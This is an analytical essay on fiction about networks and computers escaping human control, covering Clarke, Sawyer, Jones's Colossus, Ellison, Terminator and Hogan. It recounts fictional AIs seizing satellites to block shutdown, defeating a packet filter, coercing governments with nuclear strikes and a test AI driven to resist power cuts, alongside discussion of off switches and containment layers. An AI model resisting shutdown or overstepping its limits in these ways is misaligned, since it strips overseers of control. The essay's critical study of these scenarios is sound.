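His colleagues ask what such a mind could perceive and do. Williams says that broadcasting stations, computers and radar would serve as its senses, and that every remote-controlled machine on Earth could be a limb. Another engineer realizes that this explains the delay, since the mind was conceived at midnight and born at 0150, and the sound on the line was its birth cry. The café lights have been flickering throughout the conversation, and Williams adds that a newborn baby looks for food and that this one needs only electricity.

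By now the reader understands what is happening better than the engineers do. An airliner has come in much too low. A colleague has brought in a bank statement, computed since midnight, crediting him with almost a billion pounds. The traffic outside has stopped, there has been an explosion in the distance, and the inside pages of the newspaper are gibberish. The BBC's one o'clock news reports industrial accidents, closed banks and airports, and three unexplained salvoes of missiles from American bases.

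The bank statement resembles Mike's absurd cheque. Mike meant the cheque as a joke, and Mannie could ask him about it, but the engineers can't ask the network anything. Their best guess is that it is playing and breaking things, as babies do. The journalist John Markoff's one-sentence summary from 2009, which History of Information quotes, likewise describes a network that acts like a newborn and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Nothing in the story suggests that the network dislikes people or has even noticed them.

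Williams's theory fits everything the engineers have seen, but a bad fault in the new satellite links might fit too. They never try to find out which explanation is right. Mannie needed a week of odd questions to convince himself about Mike. The engineers have less time, but they also have less need to be certain, because the sensible response in either case is to disconnect the new equipment and argue about consciousness later. Willy Smith, the most sceptical of them, is the first to suggest this. He says that even if Williams is right, they need only switch off the satellites and the world will be back where it was the day before. It would be expensive, and people would have to send telegrams again, but civilization would survive.

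Smith is right about how disruptive it would be to cut off the satellites. Leinster's tank had been indispensable for years, but Clarke's satellites have been in service for thirteen hours, and hardly anybody can have come to depend on them yet. Cutting them off will never again cause so little disruption. But the next item on the news is that the satellites have stopped responding to commands from the ground, and then the radio goes silent across the whole dial.

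Clarke doesn't explain how the network took the satellites, but it most likely used the ground equipment that sends their commands, which would also be on the network. An off switch that works through the system it is meant to stop is only as reliable as that system. Facebook's engineers had a harmless version of this problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected the company's data centres and also disabled many of the tools they would normally have used to fix it. They could send people to the buildings, which isn't possible with a satellite.

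Clarke worked out the principles of satellite communication in 1945. In *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, an address for the telephone's centenary, Clarke (1977) predicted that satellites would help to unite humanity in a "United States of Earth". He doesn't mention "Dial F for Frankenstein" there, but he recalls trying to frighten the United States in 1960 with another *Playboy* story, about a Chinese plot to brainwash Americans with pornographic satellite television. He calls science fiction an early warning system and suggests that describing a future may help to prevent it. He evidently saw no conflict between giving such warnings and wanting the satellites built.

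### What Tim Berners-Lee said about it

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1989. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says he has described Clarke's story as one of the seeds of the idea, and History of Information quotes a similar claim from the *Independent* newspaper. Neither source quotes him directly.

In the Academy of Achievement interview *Sir Timothy Berners-Lee*, he says nearly the opposite. Someone had once told him they were afraid that the web would become conscious and take over, and he asked whether they meant something like "Dial F for Frankenstein". Other interviewers then seized on the example. He uses the title as a label for the fear of the web waking up, "like a baby taking its first cry", and adds, "But I wouldn't say that it was an inspiration for doing the web."

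Time's May 1997 profile, *Tim Berners-Lee*, reports that Berners-Lee read "Dial F for Frankenstein" in adolescence. He recalls it as being about "crossing the critical threshold of number of neurons". He also remembers computers being connected, whereas Clarke mostly wrote about telephone exchanges, so he had updated the story a little. It probably gave him a way to talk about the web after he had built it.

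He has been fairly consistently cautious about whether the web could do what Clarke's network does. In 1995 remarks collected by Elon University, he noted that web documents, people and neurons can all form random associations. He said that neurons sometimes work as a team and people do so in parts, but he doubted that anyone would bet on web objects making sense as a whole. In the Time profile, he warned against thinking of the web as a literal global brain, though he expected it to have "emergent properties" that nobody could predict. He told the Academy of Achievement that it is still difficult to get from how two computers interact to how the whole web behaves.

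His worries were mostly about people. In the *Time* interview, quoted by The WELL (1997), an early online community, he warned that the web could help cranks find twenty or thirty others convinced of the same things. When Farndale (2008) compared him to Dr Frankenstein in an interview, he replied that the web does have arms and legs, but that "the arms and legs are humanity"; in Clarke's story they are machines.

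Berners-Lee's position on AI is different. In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, an essay that accompanied his 2025 memoir, he says he is not concerned about sentient robots turning on their creators. But he can imagine an AI that runs a company, chooses goals that are bad for humanity and argues for its own upgrade until it is out of control, and he concludes that "the AI must be contained". He also says that a neural network with as many connections as a brain has neurons begins to show abilities that surprise its makers. Like Mannie, he is comparing connections with cells, and a brain has thousands of times more connections than cells.

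### A mind made of lost packets

In *AI and Sci-Fi*, a speech to a quantum-computing institute in Waterloo, Ontario, Sawyer (2012) argues from human history that Clarke was right. He says that people with modern-looking skulls lived for 150,000 years without art, jewellery or grave goods. Then, about 50,000 years ago, intelligence and consciousness appeared in brains that had evolved for other purposes. Sawyer reasons that if this happened once, it could happen again in a network.

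The archaeological evidence supports him less than he thinks, because excavators in South Africa have found engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old, which suggests a slower change. A brain is also a poor example of hardware built for something else, because whatever ancient people used theirs for involved learning and remembering.

His criticism of other writers is more convincing. He says earlier novels either put the machine's awakening offstage, as William Gibson does in *Neuromancer* (1984), or leave out the difficult parts. He quotes a passage from *The Adolescence of P-1* in which a newly intelligent program reads the *New York Times* and Shakespeare, and asks how it understands any English. The trilogy is partly an attempt to answer that question, and its account of accidental emergence is more detailed than Clarke's or Heinlein's.

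Data crosses the internet in small packets. Each packet carries a counter called "time to live", which every router that forwards it reduces by one. Routers discard a packet when its counter reaches zero, so lost packets don't circulate for ever. According to Logos con carne's *Sawyer*, a blog post on the trilogy, Sawyer imagines that buggy software has corrupted this counter in a growing number of packets, so that they never expire. Each time one of them passes through a router, its checksum, a number used to detect errors, flips between odd and even. Billions of stray packets therefore switch on and off like bits, and together they form a cellular automaton.

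A cellular automaton is normally a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, each cell changes according to a fixed rule that depends on the state of its neighbours. Some automata with very simple rules can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough room and time. This makes the idea more plausible than it may sound, because it requires only that the internet's owners left stray data on the network, not that they built anything like a brain.

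But while Sawyer's packets supply the cells of an automaton, they don't have much of a rule for responding to their neighbours. They flip because they have moved, whatever the packets around them are doing, and their neighbours keep changing. Even with a rule, an automaton that can compute anything would still have to arrive at the particular computation that makes a mind, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

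The packets provide the raw material, but Logos con carne says that two events make the entity self-aware, and identifies one as the data stream from a girl's eye. The other is a shutdown in China, where the government has killed thousands of villagers to stop a bird flu outbreak and cuts most of the country's internet off from the rest of the world to suppress the news. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* quotes the lines in *Wake* where the half-formed mind feels the cut as "Upheaval. A massive disturbance." The cut divides the mind in two, and each part encounters something other than itself for the first time. When the links return, the parts merge again, but the distinction between self and other remains.

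Clarke's network wakes when people connect its parts, whereas Sawyer's begins to wake when the Chinese government cuts part of it off. The government is trying to contain information and does not know that a mind is present. Its isolation of the network helps create the mind that another government soon tries to destroy.

### The girl who teaches it to read

Caitlin Decter is nearly sixteen, good at mathematics, and was born blind because her retinas encode visual signals incorrectly. A Japanese researcher, Masayuki Kuroda, puts an implant behind her left eye. It sends the signals to a pocket device she calls the eyePod, which passes them over the internet to his servers in Japan for correction and then returns them to her optic nerve.

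She can see the web's structure before she can see the world, and she notices a shimmering background behind the ordinary traffic. She and Kuroda test it with statistics that researchers use on languages. In a typical language, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often, a pattern called Zipf's law. The background fits this pattern, so they suspect that it carries information. Their test is more methodical than Mannie's odd questions, but it isn't conclusive, because city sizes follow much the same law without encoding a message.

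Meanwhile the entity is watching Caitlin. Logos con carne explains that her visual data, unlike the abstract coding of digital video, resembles real nerve signals and so corresponds directly to what is in front of her. The entity learns to see as she does. She has to learn printed letters from scratch, and it learns them with her. When she looks at the background pattern, it sees itself as if in a mirror. It eventually contacts her through the implant, and later takes the name Webmind and comes to think of itself as "he".

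Sawyer modelled the relationship on Helen Keller, the deafblind American, and her teacher Annie Sullivan, who had also been blind until an operation restored her sight. Webmind has the web's text from the start but can't read it, and he needs somebody to connect the symbols to the things they stand for. Once Caitlin has done that, he quickly reads Wikipedia, the free books of Project Gutenberg and then the rest of the web's text. The trilogy covers only a few weeks.

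Like Mike, Webmind wakes alone and befriends the first person who talks to him. Sawyer makes that person a kind, clever fifteen-year-old with sensible parents. As in Mike's case, meeting a good person first is lucky for both the AI and everybody else.

### An agency looking for an off switch

In the WWW trilogy, WATCH, an American agency that monitors the internet for threats, notices Webmind's exchanges with Caitlin. According to Logos con carne, the government already has a protocol for an AI's arrival, under which humanity's only hope is to destroy the AI at once, or at least to keep an incorruptible off switch within easy reach. The Lunar Authority had no such plan, and its staff did not notice Mike for a year. In Sawyer's novels, WATCH finds the AI within weeks, and the difficulty is deciding what to do next.

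The internet has no off switch because its designers wanted a network that would keep working when parts of it failed. Any government can cut off its own territory, as China does in *Wake* and as Egypt really did for several days in January 2011, but Webmind would survive in the rest of the network. To shut him down, all the governments would have to act together, and each would also shut down its own banks, hospitals and telephones.

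Webmind's one weak point is a recognizable defect in the packets he is made of. Although he is spread everywhere, routers could discard those packets and let everything else through, which would kill him and leave the network running. WATCH tries this at a single switching centre in the second book, and the filter begins to work, but Webmind and Caitlin defeat it by flooding the centre with traffic.

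A mind that has no location can still have a signature, and a filter that recognizes it would be much less disruptive than a shutdown. But the agency would struggle to install the filter secretly, because the target reads everyone's email and thousands of companies in many countries own the routers. All the routers would need new software before the target found out.

Webmind's own answer is to announce himself to the whole world, and he eliminates spam as a gift. Logos con carne points out the irony that he then has to send a bulk email to everybody. The gift is popular, but it also shows how much he controls, because to remove all the spam he has to inspect everyone's mail and decide what they receive. In a comment below the post, the blogger takes from the trilogy the idea that surveillance can be a blessing if the one watching is wise and trustworthy, like a good parent. But if Webmind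 turned out not to be, people would have no way to dismiss him, as they usually can a watchman.

One of the protocol's creators still believes Webmind must die and keeps looking for a way to kill him, but Webmind makes himself so useful that the argument for killing him loses support, and the conflict never reaches a decisive battle. In *Wonder* he addresses the United Nations and helps end one-party rule in China without bloodshed. In an epilogue set billions of years later, he is the last consciousness on Earth, after humans and other machine minds have gone to the stars. He can't follow them because his consciousness can't leave the internet, which is the only limit on him that lasts to the end and one that nobody imposed.

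### Why Sawyer made it kind

Sawyer says he wrote the trilogy out of frustration with the three outcomes that films and television had offered for people who meet a superior machine: extermination in *The Terminator*, subjugation in *The Matrix*, and absorption by the Borg in *Star Trek*. He wanted a plausible fourth outcome, in which humanity survives with its liberty, dignity and individuality. Some readers guessed that the third book would be called *Worship*, but he wanted to avoid the ending he saw in *Colossus*, where people are forced to worship the machine they made. He was also responding to Gibson. *Wake* borrows the first line of *Neuromancer*, about a sky the colour of a dead television channel, and adds that this means a cheery blue.

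Critics have accused Sawyer of wishful thinking. The blog Logos con carne quotes a review in Canada's *National Post* that found his "Pollyanna faith in the benefits of technology" close to "the rankest propaganda". The blogger loves the books but concedes that Sawyer overdoes it in the third. One of the blog's readers remarks that if Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, had written about Webmind, it would probably have turned into Skynet, the murderous network of the *Terminator* films. Crichton could have kept the packets, the shutdown and the girl and changed only the ending, because nothing in the mechanism determines what the mind will want.

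Sawyer does give reasons, and he has Webmind present them to the United Nations. People evolved where food and land were scarce, so one person's gain was another's loss, whereas Webmind grew up among data, which a million people can have at once. He also depends on people to generate electricity and maintain the equipment, and a nuclear war would be as deadly for him as for them. He has found no sign of alien minds, and "without humanity," he says, "I am alone." He likes human company because people are free and creative.

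The first reason overlooks the hardware. Data can be copied freely, but electricity and processors can't, and Clarke's engineers saw at once that a newborn network would need a lot of electricity. Dependence is a better argument, though it gives Webmind more reason to keep the power stations staffed than to treat the staff well. It would also stop applying once machines could do the maintenance. Webmind dismisses enslavement partly by saying he has no idea how anyone would manage it, which is weak reassurance given that he has read everything. Only the last reason protects human freedom, and it depends on a liking for lively company that Sawyer chose to give him.

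Sawyer is less cheerful outside the novels. He told *Slate* that the web's growth will reach a tipping point after which nobody can do anything about it, and said, "Should we be afraid of it? Absolutely." He also said a conscious internet would have a psychology very different from ours, because it would have no rivals or companions and every reason to expect to last as long as the planet. In the novels, Webmind tells the United Nations that even a minor setback to civilization might destroy him, and offers this as a reason to trust him. A network that expected to last as long as the planet would not have that reason to behave well.

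## Two defence computers are allowed to connect in Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two superpowers discuss a single link between the computers that command their nuclear missiles, then approve it with conditions. Clarke's engineers, by contrast, begin to wonder what they have made only after they have joined the world's telephone exchanges. By the end of Jones's book, the two computers rule the world together.

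Jones was an Englishman who, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F*, claimed to have been a naval commander throughout the Second World War. His novel takes place in the 1990s, after the United States and Canada have merged. Joseph Sargent's film version for Universal, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, drops the merger but keeps most of the plot.

Reference works give different dates for the film. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* and BFI's *Colossus the Forbin Project* both give 1969, but TCM's *The Forbin Project* records that it opened in New York on 4 May 1970. The earlier year probably refers to its production. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the AI researcher David Pynadath (2007) claims that Universal made the film before *2001: A Space Odyssey* and held it back because it was so grim. That seems unlikely, because *2001* came out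 in April 1968 and, according to the fan blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), *Colossus*'s exterior scenes show a museum in Berkeley that had just opened that year.

The builders of Colossus want a machine that makes decisions, but they don't expect it to have its own goals. They also don't foresee what will happen when it can communicate with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart.

### A mountain with no way in

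In the novel, Colossus takes ten years to plan and build, according to SFFWorld's review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*. In the film, it fills caverns under the Rocky Mountains and has its own nuclear reactor. Its designer, Dr Charles Forbin, makes a last inspection, walks out over a retractable bridge and uses a remote control to flood the entrance with radiation. Weidenbaum (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (41)*, sees the gleam of a new parent in his eye. From then on, Colossus collects data from more than a hundred thousand sensors and listening devices, decides whether an attack is coming, and fires the missiles itself. Forbin tells a television audience that it is "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes a similar claim from the novel, that "no human being can touch Colossus".

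The President has a serious argument for giving Colossus this power. In the novel, as the blog Probe/Search shows, he quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. People who hold nuclear weapons will eventually make a mistake, so a machine that feels no fear, hate or envy looks safer. He adds that Colossus cannot act unless there is a threat, but he has left Colossus to decide what counts as one.

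In the novel, Forbin has doubts from the start, but the President overrides them. In EBSCO's plot summary, a worried colleague says that *Frankenstein* should be banned reading for scientists, and Forbin replies that non-scientists should have to read it. In the film, the line becomes that *Frankenstein* "ought to be required reading for all scientists", and Forbin is at first as pleased with Colossus as the politicians are. The engineers are more to blame in the film, because in the novel they at least saw the danger.

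### Why there is no off switch

TCM's synopsis calls Colossus "the ultimate nuclear deterrent", which explains its design. Deterrence depends on the enemy believing that an attack will bring retaliation. An enemy might doubt this because it hopes to wreck the controls before anybody can fire, or because it thinks a President won't order the deaths of millions of people. The mountain protects the controls. Removing the off switch makes the threat more credible on both counts, because then neither a saboteur nor a frightened President can call off the retaliation.

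Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirised this reasoning. Its Soviet doomsday machine will go off if anyone tries to disarm it, but it fails to deter because the Soviet leaders haven't told anybody yet. The President in *Colossus* avoids that mistake by announcing his machine to the world on the day it takes over.

Radiation will stop Forbin as surely as it stops a Soviet agent. Later in the film he tells his staff that sabotage is hopeless because they have spent "eleven thousand man years" making Colossus impenetrable. In a tongue-in-cheek article, Pynadath usefully contrasts Colossus with HAL 9000. HAL came out of a space programme, and an astronaut could shut down its higher functions, whereas Colossus came out of a defence programme whose sponsors worried more about other people than about the technology.

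SFFWorld's reviewer reports that the novel's characters leave out safeguards because these would make Colossus vulnerable, and finds this "plausible, but not great". He would expect years of testing. He is right about that, and deterrence did not rule it out. Forbin could have run Colossus for a year with the missiles disconnected to see what it did. Instead, his team find out what they have built only after giving up the means of stopping it, as the engineers do in Brown's "Answer".

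### The request for a link

Colossus's first important message in the film is "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union then announces its own defence computer, Guardian. The CIA had noticed signs of a large Soviet defence project, but Colossus has worked out what the project is and exactly where it is. Asked how, Forbin can only suggest that "Colossus may be built better than we thought."

Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. The novel's publisher, Hachette Australia, stresses the word "asks" in its blurb, because Forbin's computer shouldn't be able to ask for anything. In the film, Forbin suspects his staff of a prank. They reason that if Colossus is still under control, a request they ignore will sit in the queue and come up again every half hour. Forbin tells it that no line is available and that it must not repeat the message. Half an hour passes in silence, and everyone is relieved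 to still be in charge, though the silence shows only that Colossus will obey an order about messages.

Other warning signs are that Colossus's computing power has increased about two-hundredfold and that the part that imitates human learning isn't behaving as expected. The President agrees to the link anyway, because the Americans know almost nothing about Guardian, and Colossus could find out what it can do. He requires the staff to stop any classified information from getting through. The Soviet government accepts a similar arrangement, so each side is using its own computer to spy on the other's. According to Probe/Search, Forbin argues so fiercely against the link that the President plans to dismiss him, but other summaries of the novel say he agrees because the request seems to fit Colossus's defensive mission.

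By this time isolation is nearly the only control the Americans have left. Colossus has the missiles and its own power supply, but it still needs people to give it a transmitter. The Americans give it one in exchange for intelligence about a rival.

The two computers start with simple multiplication, then move on to calculus and to mathematics that nobody in the room can follow, "like five years of Cal-tech in fifteen seconds", as a character in the film says. In the novel, the mathematician Jack Fisher realizes that Colossus has taken the theory of gravitation further than any human physicist. Finally the machines invent a language of their own. The staff can't read it, so they can't block secrets as the President required. They have no evidence that Colossus has revealed any, and no way to check.

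The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's article on Jones places Colossus's consciousness after this exchange. Yet Colossus had already found Guardian and, without being programmed to, asked for the line, so the link seems to have strengthened an independence it already had. *Colossus*, an essay on the film hosted by the University of Southern California, notes that the film reached cinemas a few months after the first connection on the ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet. Connecting distant computers was still new, and the engineers doing it were struggling to get the machines to exchange anything useful.

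### Cutting the line

The President and the Soviet leader, talking through an interpreter, agree to disconnect both machines at the same moment. Governments would have needed this kind of cooperation to shut down Sawyer's Webmind, and here the two leaders arrange it in one conversation. Colossus looks for another route. In *Colossus*, a review of the film, Jovial Jay compares this search to the way internet traffic finds its way around a broken line. When the search fails, Colossus demands the link back. The officials refuse because they think giving in now would make it far harder to be firm later. Colossus replies that action will be taken, and the President falls back on his rank and tells it, "You will obey your superiors."

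Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil complex and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. Neither government can shoot down the missile heading for its territory, because it has handed its defences to the machine it is trying to punish. The governments reconnect the line within minutes. In the film, Colossus then destroys the missile on its way to Texas, but the other missile wipes out the oil complex and a nearby town. A radio bulletin attributes the destruction to a meteorite and reports up to six thousand casualties. The American public hears that a missile test went wrong.

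The officials cut the line but could not make Colossus accept it. Colossus is now deterring its own government, and it succeeds because nobody doubts that it will fire, which is the reason its builders gave for removing the off switch.

### Sabotage under surveillance

Forbin flies to Rome for a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin. The computers find out, order Forbin home and, by threatening Moscow, force Soviet agents to kill Kuprin. Colossus then has cameras and microphones installed to monitor Forbin. Forbin persuades it that a man needs privacy with his mistress, and Colossus agrees after negotiating how many nights a week he requires, as opposed to wants. A colleague, Dr Cleo Markham, poses as the mistress and carries messages between Forbin and his team.

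The resistance has two plans. The first is to replace the warheads' triggers with dummies as the missiles come up for routine service, which should take three years. Colossus appears to help when it orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, because this brings every missile in for servicing much sooner. The second plan is to overload Colossus with a test program that looks ordinary. Colossus recognizes the overload as deliberate and has the programmers executed. It also knows about the dummies, and blows up missiles in their silos in both countries as punishment.

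Disarming the missiles was the better idea because, as the film's President says, Colossus without its weapons would be just a "souped-up adding machine". But the conspirators had to keep a secret for years from a machine that controlled their telephones and kept getting cleverer. The blog Probe/Search complains that in the film they brief one another in a White House room full of telephones and screens that Colossus can tap, whereas in the novel they send messages only by courier. The plot still fails in the novel. According to the blog, Colossus can't set off the warhead they have altered, so it has a Soviet missile fired at the silo. Other summaries say that Colossus detonates the altered warhead and then sends a Soviet missile to Los Angeles.

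Colossus then announces itself to the world as the voice of World Control. It promises to end war, famine and disease, and orders Forbin to build a larger machine on Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel) after the inhabitants have been moved out. "We can coexist, but only on my terms," it says, and it predicts that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!", though the novel's last word is a less certain "Never?"

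The builders asked for a machine that would prevent war, and it does, so this is hard to call a malfunction. Frame Rated's *Colossus* reports that Sargent wanted viewers to begin by fearing that the computer would take over and to end by fearing that it wouldn't. That shift is difficult for viewers who have just watched the computer kill thousands of people, though no human leader in the film has a better plan for peace.

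### AM and Skynet

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), China, Russia and the United States each build an underground computer, called AM, because their war has become too complicated for people to run. The builders keep "adding on this element and that element" until the machines have honeycombed the planet. One day AM wakes up, links itself together and kills everyone except five people, whom it has been torturing for 109 years when the story opens. This is closer to accidental emergence than *Colossus* is, since the builders give AM a mind inadvertently, and AM makes the link without asking anybody. Ted, the narrator, believes that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war. Nobody has any prospect of switching AM off, but Ted and another captive manage to kill the rest of the group, which puts them out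 of AM's reach. AM then turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature so that he can't kill himself.

Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, has no single origin. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes it as a powerful new defence computer that people had connected to everything and trusted to run it all. It "got smart" and decided that all humans were a threat. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that its makers copied their technology from the remains of a machine that Skynet had sent back in time. After the military removes human decisions from strategic defence, Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to unplug it, it starts a nuclear war. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet is software. The generals give it full access to their networks to remove a virus that is spreading through the world's computers, unaware that the virus is Skynet.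 The heroes look for its central computer and discover that there isn't one. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that consumers are eager to install. Over thirty years of films, it changes from a machine that its operators try to unplug to a program with no fixed location, but in most versions people still give it access themselves.

### Are these stories about AI or about nuclear weapons?

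One could object that the computers in these plots are dangerous mainly because they control nuclear missiles. Pynadath suggests that Colossus could have got the same results with a single rule, "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X," which a very stupid machine could follow. On this view, *Colossus* is a warning against automatic nuclear retaliation, a mistake that governments could avoid without knowing anything about AI, and mostly have. By most accounts Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The University of Southern California's essay calls the film's critique "obvious and implausible", partly because the President seems so untroubled by giving a computer irrevocable control.

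The usual reply is that giving a machine authority is the same step whatever the authority covers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's article on the film takes its message to be that people, though idiotic, should keep their autonomy even at the risk of a third world war. The same would apply to a machine that ran the food supply. Heinlein's Mike was dangerous without any warheads, because he ran the air supply and the grain catapult. Frame Rated gives a more recent version of the argument, in which each side in an AI arms race might make its weapons hard to deactivate for security, and then be unable to deactivate them itself.

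The reply is stronger than the objection, because Pynadath's rule leaves Y undefined. A simple doomsday device poses only the threat its builders chose, and other countries can live with it by not attacking. Colossus finds Guardian, detects the sabotage and keeps thinking of new demands, which nobody can satisfy in advance. The missiles give it the power to coerce people, but it needs its intelligence to use that power to rule them.

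The objection still holds for the off switch. The Lunar Authority made Mike hard to stop only through carelessness, and a bank or a waterworks would gain nothing by making its computer unstoppable. Nuclear deterrence gives a government a reason to do so deliberately, and in Colossus the President considers that reason good enough to announce proudly on television.

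## A test of whether people could switch it off in The Two Faces of Tomorrow

In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), people set up an experiment on a space station to find out whether they could still switch off a powerful computer network. SFFWorld's reviewer wanted this kind of testing from Forbin, whose team started Colossus with the missiles already connected. Hogan's characters go further by trying to make their machine fight back.

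The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P* describes Hogan as a British-born systems-design engineer. He also sold computer systems to scientists for the American manufacturer DEC, as he recalls in Truesdale's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* (1993). He told Grossberg, in *The Hogan interview, part 2*, that every science-fiction writer has to write one time-travel story and one book about artificial intelligence, so he may not have thought hard about choosing the subject. But he complained that the genre turned scientists into caricatures, and he took pride in showing how they really work. The plot of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* accordingly follows a research project, with a prototype, a proposal and a trial.

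The scientists create the mind in the experiment deliberately. They fear that one could emerge by accident in TITAN, the network that runs most of civilization, and they would rather encounter such a mind first in a place they can destroy.

### The quickest way to move a ridge

By the 2040s the network TITAN has helped end war and hunger, and its owners have given it units that can write their own programs. The novel opens on the Moon, where engineers ask TITAN to clear a ridge, expecting it to send earth-moving machines. TITAN finds a faster method and bombards the ridge with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher built to throw lunar material into space. People working nearby barely survive.

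Heinlein's Mike attacks Earth in a similar way, but he knows what he is doing and the rebels publish the targets. TITAN is using a launcher to remove a ridge and doesn't know it is attacking anybody. A reader's review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* on LibraryThing calls the computer's behaviour "logical, but not reasonable".

TITAN obeys its orders. The engineers wanted the ridge removed soon, and TITAN removed it. They didn't specify that the method must not kill them, because a human contractor would have known that. Another LibraryThing reviewer defines the missing common sense as the "unspoken constraints on what solutions a computer can use". Making TITAN more obedient would not have helped, and if a new rule had banned bombarding ridges, it could still have found another dangerous shortcut. Even Asimov's rule against harming people would work only if the machine recognized that people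 were nearby and that falling rock would hurt them.

Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, is already working on this problem. His experimental program, FISE, controls a simulated man called Hector, who in one comic scene tries to fry an egg. Recipes leave many constraints unstated, such as keeping the shell out of the pan, so a program can follow every written step and still fail. The egg poses the same problem as the ridge, but Hector can't hurt anyone while he learns.

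Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, may have helped Hogan with these ideas. A reader who reviewed the novel in 1991 mentions its acknowledgements to Minsky and finds the description of TITAN reminiscent of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which explains a mind as the joint work of many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. That book came out in 1986, seven years after the novel, but Minsky had been developing the theory since the early 1970s. The two men certainly talked later. Truesdale repeats Hogan's story that Minsky, on hearing the premise of a different novel, paced his living room and declared that it might just work.

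Hogan also discusses Minsky in *Mind Matters*, his later non-fiction book on AI. According to Van Cleave's 1998 review, also titled *Mind Matters*, Hogan paraphrases Minsky as saying that a smart machine will probably have to use inconsistent or defective logic. Such a machine would have rules of thumb for everyday life, as people do, and Van Cleave adds that it could then be wrong as often as people are. This is awkward for Dyer's project, because common sense might have saved the engineers on the Moon, but a machine that had it could still make mistakes.

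### Forward or back

After the accident, the authorities could remove the self-programming units and return to a simpler network. But according to a synopsis on LibraryThing, technology has become too complicated for people to handle, and even the network is starting to struggle. Leinster's technician would not shut down the tank because the whole economy ran through it. TITAN's owners are in the same position, because with a simpler network they would lose some of the peace and plenty they now take for granted.

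Or they could upgrade TITAN to give it the common sense it lacks. To reject a bad solution that nobody has forbidden, a machine has to know a great deal about the world and what people want, and it must be free to depart from the most literal reading of an order. The upgrade would therefore give more discretion to a system that has just used its discretion badly. According to the publisher's synopsis in Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), which reissues the novel together with a later one, it would give the network "an unprecedented degree of independent decision making".

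As the 1991 reviewer explains Hogan's concern, a computer could threaten people without hating them or even knowing that they exist. It only has to discover by trial and error that some action helps it do what it is driven to do. If that action were diverting a city's electricity, people would see an attack, though the motive might be curiosity or a programmed feature that had grown into an obsession. They would then try to stop the machine, and it might learn to prevent that, again by trial and error.

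Dyer and his girlfriend, Laura Fenning, spend much of the first half arguing about whether a computer network should run the Earth. One reader complains that Dyer doesn't think of the experiment until page 106, and several found the discussions slow. Another was relieved that the characters consider the consequences, since stories of this kind usually need someone stupid or blindly ambitious to start the plot. The long debate makes the plot more believable, because it's hard to imagine a government giving a space station to a computer that might kill people without a thorough argument first.

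### A station built to be attacked

Dyer proposes to build a version of the upgraded system elsewhere and try to defeat it. The site is a newly completed space station called Janus, after the Roman god with two faces, and the system is called Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a synopsis of Yukinobu Hoshino's manga adaptation, describes the station as "a world in miniature". People live aboard, and Spartacus runs the station much as TITAN runs the Earth.

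The team gives Spartacus a strong drive to survive and then threatens its power supply in a series of escalating attacks. They reason that if people can beat a machine that is determined to stay on, they should be able to switch off TITAN, which nobody has given such a drive. Colossus had to order people to install its cameras, but Spartacus has a large and ingenious collection of repair drones. The drones are there for maintenance, but one that can mend a power cable can also get in the way of somebody trying to cut it.

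The experiment has several layers of containment. The first is isolation, since the station is in space and Spartacus is separate from TITAN. Aboard Janus, the scientists can try to shut the system down, and soldiers under General Mark Linsay can fight it. If these measures fail, the authorities can destroy the station with a nuclear explosion.

Two of these layers are weaker than they look. The scientists can't count on shutting Spartacus down, because they have come to find out whether anyone can. The bomb doesn't depend on Spartacus's cooperation, but it would kill anyone still aboard, so it works only if the commander is willing to use it. The builders of Colossus removed the off switch partly because they feared a President would hesitate in the same way.

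Distance is the best of the precautions. Dyer holds his test on a space station, so a failure would mean losing the station rather than a region on Earth. Operators at Chernobyl did not have that protection in April 1986, when they ran a test that also concerned an interrupted power supply. They were testing whether a turbine that was running down could keep the cooling pumps going during a power cut. They had disabled several safety systems, and the reactor exploded about a hundred kilometres from Kyiv.

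### What Spartacus learns

Spartacus first has to learn that its power can fail. It can find out by experiment which repairs restore the power, without knowing who or what is interrupting it. The people know they are running a test, but all Spartacus can detect is a fault that keeps coming back in a new form.

The designers underestimated Spartacus. According to the synopsis on LibraryThing, Dyer foresaw no serious problems and had built more initiative into it than he realized. The 1991 reviewer finds the planners' expectations far too conservative and asks, "Don't these guys read sf?" In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, an unfavourable review on a science-fiction site, TC (1999) grows tired of people being amazed whenever the machine makes a simple inference. The criticism is fair, since the characters chose a machine for its ability to find solutions that nobody had thought of. But their mistake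 is believable, because planners can prepare only for moves they can imagine, and TITAN first alarmed them with a move that nobody had imagined.

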